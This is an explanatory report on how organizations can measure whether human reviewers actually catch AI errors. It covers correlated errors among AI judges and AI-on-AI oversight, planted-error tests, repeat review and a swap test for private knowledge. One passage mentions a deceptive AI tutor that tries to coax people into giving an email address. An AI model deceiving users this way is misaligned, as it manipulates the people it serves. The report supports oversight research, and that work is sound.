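Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models as judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges did little to close this gap.

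By the same kind of measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, so people may share fewer errors than models do. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, and some of the models' apparent shared errors may be cases where the models were right. This means we can't tell from this comparison which group has the worse shared bias.

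Gorbett and colleagues studied what happens when one AI checks another. They examined 15 openly available models and measured false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if the first model accepts every false claim that the second does. In the study, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, after an adjustment for some models' tendency to say yes. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 points of this and correlation added the other 4.0, so the models' individual accuracy mattered more than their diversity.

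For the same reason, choosing an overseer from a different model family helped only a little. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it didn't fall at all with another way of reading the activity.

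#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. The rest included cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. The workers faced the same limit when they questioned an AI.

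These rates are probably too high for the best current systems, because the models gave one-word answers and those able to reason before answering had that ability switched off. But the models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one AI checks another's writing.

### What people still catch

People could remain useful even if they are less accurate than AI overseers, as long as they notice different errors. The complementarity study found hints of this in one set of conversations with a deceptive AI tutor, where people did about as well as GPT-5-mini but failed on different cases. People noticed when the tutor tried to talk someone into giving it an email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. The set was small, so the division may be less clear elsewhere.

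*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three real work sessions at an X-ray facility, in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the data and chose where on a sample to measure next. The researchers used the complete transcripts to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error.

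The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but was the first to catch 57 of the 392 corrected errors (20%, 9% and 18% in the three sessions), though the agents did almost all the fixing. The scientist also introduced 21 errors, such as a wrong data folder, and the agents caught nearly all of them.

In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found the fault in the program. The scientist could catch the error because the plot showed the setting's actual effect. Similarly, the hotline workers in Pennsylvania could consult records that didn't depend on the faulty score.

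These percentages are shares of the errors that someone caught, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Some of the caught errors were trivial. The agents might have found some of the scientist's 57 later, but there was no session without a scientist for comparison. An AI system also identified the corrections from the transcripts, although two models from another company confirmed about four-fifths of its accounts of who introduced, caught and fixed each error.

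The scientist was also an expert looking at clear plots of a familiar kind of experiment. This is good evidence that a person can add something to a team of capable agents when the results are visible, but we can infer little from it about work whose results nobody can interpret. The 9% also shows how much the person's contribution can vary between sessions, even in favorable conditions.

The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted toward one arrangement of the particles and away from another, and the agents then found a bias in how they chose locations. This catch relied less on eyesight or expertise than the others did, because whether the drift was a mistake depended on what the scientist wanted to learn from the sample. An AI overseer might have spotted the drift sooner, but only if someone had told it which arrangement mattered.

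## How can an organization check which one is happening?

The researchers at the X-ray facility could work out who caught each error because they had complete transcripts. Many organizations keep only the finished version of an output. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking, because good reviewers' corrections hide how often the AI fails. If an AI is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished outputs will be right. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 50%, that figure drops only to 85%. So before testing anyone, an organization should start saving the AI's original output, what the reviewer changed, and who the reviewer was. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) also asks organizations to log the reasons for overrides.

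The tests below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest ones don't require known correct answers, so they can't show whether a correction was right.

### Show the same person the same item again

The organization can put some outputs back in a reviewer's queue a few weeks later, in their original form. These should include both outputs that the reviewer changed the first time and outputs that the reviewer left alone.

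When a reviewer sees the same outputs twice, it is better to look only at the outputs they changed the first time than at the overall rate of agreement. Someone who changes 10% of outputs at random will treat 82% of them the same way both times, mostly by leaving them alone. If the reviewer changes about 10% of the originally changed outputs again, the original changes were mostly occasion noise. If the reviewer changes 85% of them again, the changes have a stable cause, which could be a real error in each output or the reviewer's dislike of a certain phrase.

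Memory can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, so memorable items are a bad choice. Learning can make them look less consistent, because a reviewer who has learned a rule since the first round should answer differently.

### Give the same items to several people

Suppose two reviewers independently review the same 1,000 outputs and each changes 100. If their choices are unrelated, both will have changed about 10 of the same outputs. If they both changed 70 of the same outputs, something in those outputs is prompting the changes. If one reviewer changes 200 outputs and the other changes 50, the difference must come from the reviewers, because the outputs were the same.

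Treating a panel's majority answer as correct can give a perfect reviewer the same score as one who shares the panel's bias. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in scoring an AI against a panel, and the same arithmetic applies to scoring a person. Suppose the panel is right about 90% of items. A reviewer who is always right will agree with it 90% of the time. A reviewer who is right only 80% of the time can also agree with it 90% of the time, by making all of the panel's mistakes and some others.

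For tasks with no single correct answer, such as judging how rude a comment is, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a reviewer's answer with each panel member's separately and averaging the results. Getting a clear case wrong then lowers the reviewer's score more than siding with 40% of the panel on a close one.

### Ask for a judgment before showing the AI's output

In this test, the reviewer records an answer, then sees the AI's output and gives a final answer. If the reviewer first estimates 60, the AI's figure is 80, and the final answer is 65, the reviewer has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's figure.

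A reviewer who never moves toward the AI's answer is doing the task separately instead of overseeing the AI, like the sales managers who ignored the model's forecasts. If a reviewer always adopts the AI's answer, they are deferring to it. Where the organization knows some of the right answers, it can also check whether the reviewer moves further toward the AI's answer when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A reviewer who moves a quarter of the way in both cases is giving the AI a fixed weight out of habit.

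The first answer also helps distinguish deference from coincidence, because people often make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its output, as the family doctors did.

This test adds work to every case, and it may change how people behave, because someone who has written down an answer may want to defend it. People also change their minds on a second look even when they haven't seen an AI's output, so some reviewers need to take the second look without it to measure the AI's effect.

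### Plant errors among correct outputs

An organization can directly test whether a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones by mixing known errors with outputs it has checked and found correct, then measuring what share of each the reviewer changes. From those two rates it can calculate the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold, as in signal detection theory. The ICO lists a version of this as an option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

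The test needs correct outputs as much as seeded errors, and the errors should run in both directions, so that a reviewer can't score well by always being suspicious or always being lenient. Someone also has to remove the seeded errors before they reach a customer or a patient.

#### How many seeds are enough?

If a reviewer catches a share p of n seeds, the standard error of that share is:

√[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

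With 50 seeded errors and a catch rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the reviewer's true rate could easily be from 36% to 64%. If two reviewers each get 50 seeds, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 10 points, so a gap of less than about 20 points could be luck. Halving the standard error takes four times as many seeds.

If the same reviewer also rejects 10% of 50 correct outputs, their estimated sensitivity is 1.28, with a standard error of about 0.30. Using 500 correct outputs would reduce the standard error to about 0.19, and correct outputs are usually easier to get than good seeds.

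Collecting this many takes time. If 2% of outputs are seeds, a reviewer has to review 2,500 outputs to see 50 of them. A higher share would be quicker but less realistic, because people get better at spotting things that appear more often.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. It took about 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. That is enough for comparing groups, but the usual advice is to have at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9,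 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images per officer in the first six months of the study. In the last six months it would have taken 728, more than any officer saw in that period.

The number rose because officers' scores rose. Once nearly every officer catches about 90% of the seeds, the scores barely distinguish good officers from excellent ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average gets that high.

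#### Seeds that give themselves away

The study can't show whether the officers became better at finding weapons or learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so officers could see the same ones many times.

Some seeds also look fake, and officers have reported catching them for that reason, for example when a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this matters with 83 officers and 600 images, about one in six of which had a visible flaw. Poor alignment lowered the share of officers who missed the item by about 6.5 percentage points, but objects that seemed to pass through each other made no clear difference. Without the alignment flaws, the airport's overall miss rate would have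 been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so these flaws inflated the scores only a little.

Buser and colleagues also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. Seeds can therefore show which reviewers are better, but the share of seeds that reviewers catch will probably overstate the share of real errors they find. The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so a high score on the images could partly reflect a readiness to stop bags.

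Written errors raise similar problems. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types of error. The errors in the first set were so basic that the AI models caught them all. Making harder ones meant deleting text as well as adding mistakes, so that a reader would have to notice that something important was missing. Anyone testing people should expect the same difficulty. Altered numbers are the easiest errors to insert, and in the experiment with emissions figures, workers caught far more garbled numbers than misapplied rules.

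People may also try harder when they know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) criticizes the usual proficiency tests in forensic science on these grounds, since examiners know they are being tested and the packaging and paperwork look nothing like a real case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where quality staff studied how evidence normally arrives in each section, then submitted test cases that looked like real ones. An organization can tell its reviewers that such tests exist without telling them which items are tests.

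### Noticing an error and changing the answer

A seeded test can also record what reviewers think of an output separately from what they do about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's ratings. They then saw each of the AI's scores with its reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the altered scores.

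The researchers discarded 8 of the 34 planted false scores, for example because the right score was unclear. This left 26 to compare with 80 scores that the AI got right to within a point.

| What the experts did | Planted errors | Correct AI scores | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI's score | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Revised their own rating | 21% | 17% | 0.15 |

The experts were fairly good at telling wrong scores from right ones, and they noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. An organization that logged only the revisions would have concluded that its experts couldn't recognize the AI's mistakes.

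The experts were revising their own ratings, not the AI's, so an expert who spotted a false score often had good reason to change nothing. This result therefore doesn't mean that they saw the errors and failed to correct them. In ordinary review, the AI's output stands unless someone changes it, so doing nothing would have let the error through. The study shows that noticing errors and making changes need to be measured separately, but we can't use it to estimate how often people who notice an error correct it.

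The revisions were also clustered. On the correct AI scores, they all fell on 19% of the items, about 15 of the 80. The experts made roughly 163 of a possible 180 revisions on these items, so on average about nine in ten experts must have revised their rating of each one. Individual habits of revising would have spread the changes more widely. The experts may have been reacting to a real fault the AI had pointed out, or influencing one another in the discussion that the paper mentions.

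Because of this clustering, the 960 judgments of correct scores carry only about as much information about the revision rate as 90 independent ones would. If revisions on the planted errors were clustered in the same way, the standard error of the gap between 21% and 17% is about 9 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Clustering also means that giving the same 50 seeds to each of 20 reviewers provides less information than 1,000 different seeds would.

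After the experts saw the AI's unaltered scores, the average error in their video ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

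### Vary what the reviewer sees

A software fault that showed hotline workers the wrong risk scores created an accidental experiment. An organization can run a deliberate one by randomly choosing which version of the AI's output overseers see for the same kind of case.

Suppose 400 past cases each have an AI estimate on a 100-point scale. Reviewers see half of the estimates as they were and the other half raised by 10 points. If the reviewers' final answers are 4 points higher on average for the raised estimates, they have let through 40% of the added error and removed 60%. In the variance model, raising an estimate by 10 points lowers the needed change, e, by 10 and changes the correction by −10b. This gives:

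b = 1 − (difference in final answers ÷ difference in displayed estimates)

Here b is 1 − 4 ÷ 10, or 0.6. Nobody has to know the right answer to any case to run this test, because the organization knows exactly how much error it added. If final answers have a standard deviation of 10 points and each half has 200 cases, the standard error of b is about 0.1.

A high b doesn't prove that a reviewer is accurate. Someone who never looks at the AI's estimate and writes down random numbers will have a b of 1, because the added error has no effect on their answers. b may also overstate how well reviewers correct the AI's own errors. Errors are added at random to both easy and hard cases, but the AI's own errors are probably more common in cases that people also find hard.

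An organization should never do this with live decisions about bail or treatment. Closed cases and training exercises are safer. The organization can also compare two models it considers equally acceptable, or hide the output in some cases and show it in others.

### Have experts compare the versions blind

For work without a clear right answer, the organization can ask independent experts to compare the AI's original output with the reviewer's corrected version. The experts shouldn't know which is which, and the order should be random. If they prefer the original as often as the corrected version, the corrections probably do little to improve quality. The experts also need to see some outputs the reviewer left unchanged, since the worst errors may be among them.

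Experts may recognize the human version by its style or typos, and they may share the reviewers' biases. They may also disagree with each other a lot. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten people with clinical backgrounds judge the same 50 decisions by medical AI systems. Their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16).

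#### Corrections that cause new harm

Chen and colleagues' main experiment shows why it isn't enough to look at the corrected item. They replayed patients' records to AI systems in stages, so that each decision used only what was known at the time. When a system seemed to have made its first serious error, they let it continue in four different ways from the same point. Clinicians then rated what the system did at the next two stages, without knowing what feedback it had received. The figures come from 150 such events:

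| Feedback to the AI | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with the problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the decision without an explanation was hardly better than saying nothing. A full correction resolved most errors, but new problems followed more often. Full correction and bare rejection differed by 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so we can't be sure how large the effect is.

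Few of the new problems seem to have come from bad advice, since the clinicians thought 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction and 13% after a bare rejection. This difference fits their explanation but doesn't establish it.

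An AI model drafted the corrections, so the experiment tests how AI systems respond to corrections, not how well people write them. Correctors also need checking, because after adjudication the clinical reference standard confirmed an original error in only 84 of the 150 events, although the results were similar for those 84 alone. An organization whose staff oversee AI agents should therefore check an agent's next few steps after a correction instead of closing the case when the flagged error disappears.

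### Compare corrections with what happened later

Where outcomes exist, an organization can check whether the AI's original output or the corrected version came closer to them. This costs little if someone already records the outcomes, but it can take months or years. It also often needs a careful statistical design because outcomes can be missing and overrides can change them, as happened in the bail and parole studies.

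Simply comparing accuracy can also hide useful knowledge. A doctor may know something that the model doesn't and still make worse decisions overall, because the doctor is too cautious or inconsistent. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether people's judgments contain any information about the outcome that the model's inputs lack. It works like this:

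1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly so, on everything the model uses.
2. Measure how well the human judgments predicted the outcomes in these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the two human judgments, so that each case gets the judgment that belonged to the other.
4. Measure again how well the judgments predict the outcomes.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000, and count how often the shuffled judgments do at least as well as the real ones.

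An organization can test this by swapping the human judgments between pairs of cases that have identical model inputs. If the judgments add no information beyond those inputs, swapping them shouldn't matter. If swapping nearly always makes the predictions worse, the person must have been responding to something real that the inputs don't contain.

#### Bleeding patients who look the same

Alur and colleagues tried this on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, but leaves out others that a doctor might learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back after being sent home.

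Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, only 44 were informative. In the rest, the doctors treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44, the doctors admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home, and in 2 they did the reverse, a split that chance alone would almost never produce.

Yet the doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, though it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors. So the doctors knew things that the score did not include, but they also admitted many people who didn't need care. The hospital would lose that knowledge if it ignored the doctors, but it might still benefit from relying more on the score.

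#### What the swap test can't show

A positive result doesn't show that overrides improve decisions, or how many people have the extra information, since one excellent doctor in a large department could produce it. It can also arise without anyone judging individual patients well. If a doctor who habitually admits many patients works the shift with the sickest ones, that doctor will admit more people who need it. Pairing only patients who saw the same doctor would remove this problem but leave fewer pairs.

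A negative result may just mean there are too few informative pairs. With only 100 pairs, the split among the bleeding patients was 5 to 1, and randomly shuffling the judgments would produce a result at least as good about 6% of the time.

The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. If being in hospital makes urgent treatment more likely, the doctors will seem to have predicted what they partly caused. Alur and colleagues think this problem was limited in their study, because they could see which discharged patients came back and a different specialist decided on the treatment.

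If a model uses hundreds of inputs, or images and text, no two cases will match. The organization can instead pair cases with the same model score. This shows whether the reviewer adds anything to the score, but the reviewer's advantage might come from using the model's inputs better than the model does, not from private information.

### Reading the results together

Few organizations will run all of these tests, but several can be combined. For example, every reviewer could receive the same 50 seeded errors and 100 correct outputs over a few weeks, then review 50 of the 150 again later. This would measure sensitivity, compare reviewers on the same items and show how consistent each reviewer is. If the outputs come from closed cases, a missed error won't put anyone at risk.

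The patterns below can occur together, and most have more than one possible cause, so it is worth trying a remedy on a few reviewers and then retesting them.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer changes different outputs when the same ones come back | Occasion noise | Clearer criteria, shorter sessions, a second opinion on close cases |
| The reviewer is consistent but changes wrong and right outputs equally often | Correction habit | Feedback on seeded errors; less power to override until sensitivity improves |
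| The reviewer catches few seeds and rejects almost nothing | Habit of accepting, or errors that are hard to see | More time and better evidence first; if nothing changes, treat it as a habit |
| The reviewer catches most seeds but also rejects many correct outputs | Threshold too low for how accurate the AI is | Feedback on false alarms; tell reviewers how often the AI is wrong |
| Reviewers agree with each other but miss the same seeds | Shared bias | Outside experts or a different way of showing the output; more reviewers of the same kind won't help |
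| The reviewer disagrees with wrong outputs but leaves them in place | Lack of time, authority or confidence | Make corrections quicker and protect people who make them |
| Corrections go in the right direction but are too large | Too much weight on the reviewer's own view | Apply only part of each correction |
| Swapping judgments makes predictions worse, but the model alone is more accurate | Useful private information, badly weighted | Record what the reviewer knows and add it to the model |
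| Scores on seeds are high, but real errors get through | Seeds that are too easy or that reviewers recognize | Replace the seeds and check them against covert tests |
| The flagged error disappears and new ones follow | A correction that is out of date or too narrow | Review the next few steps, and withdraw corrections when the facts change |
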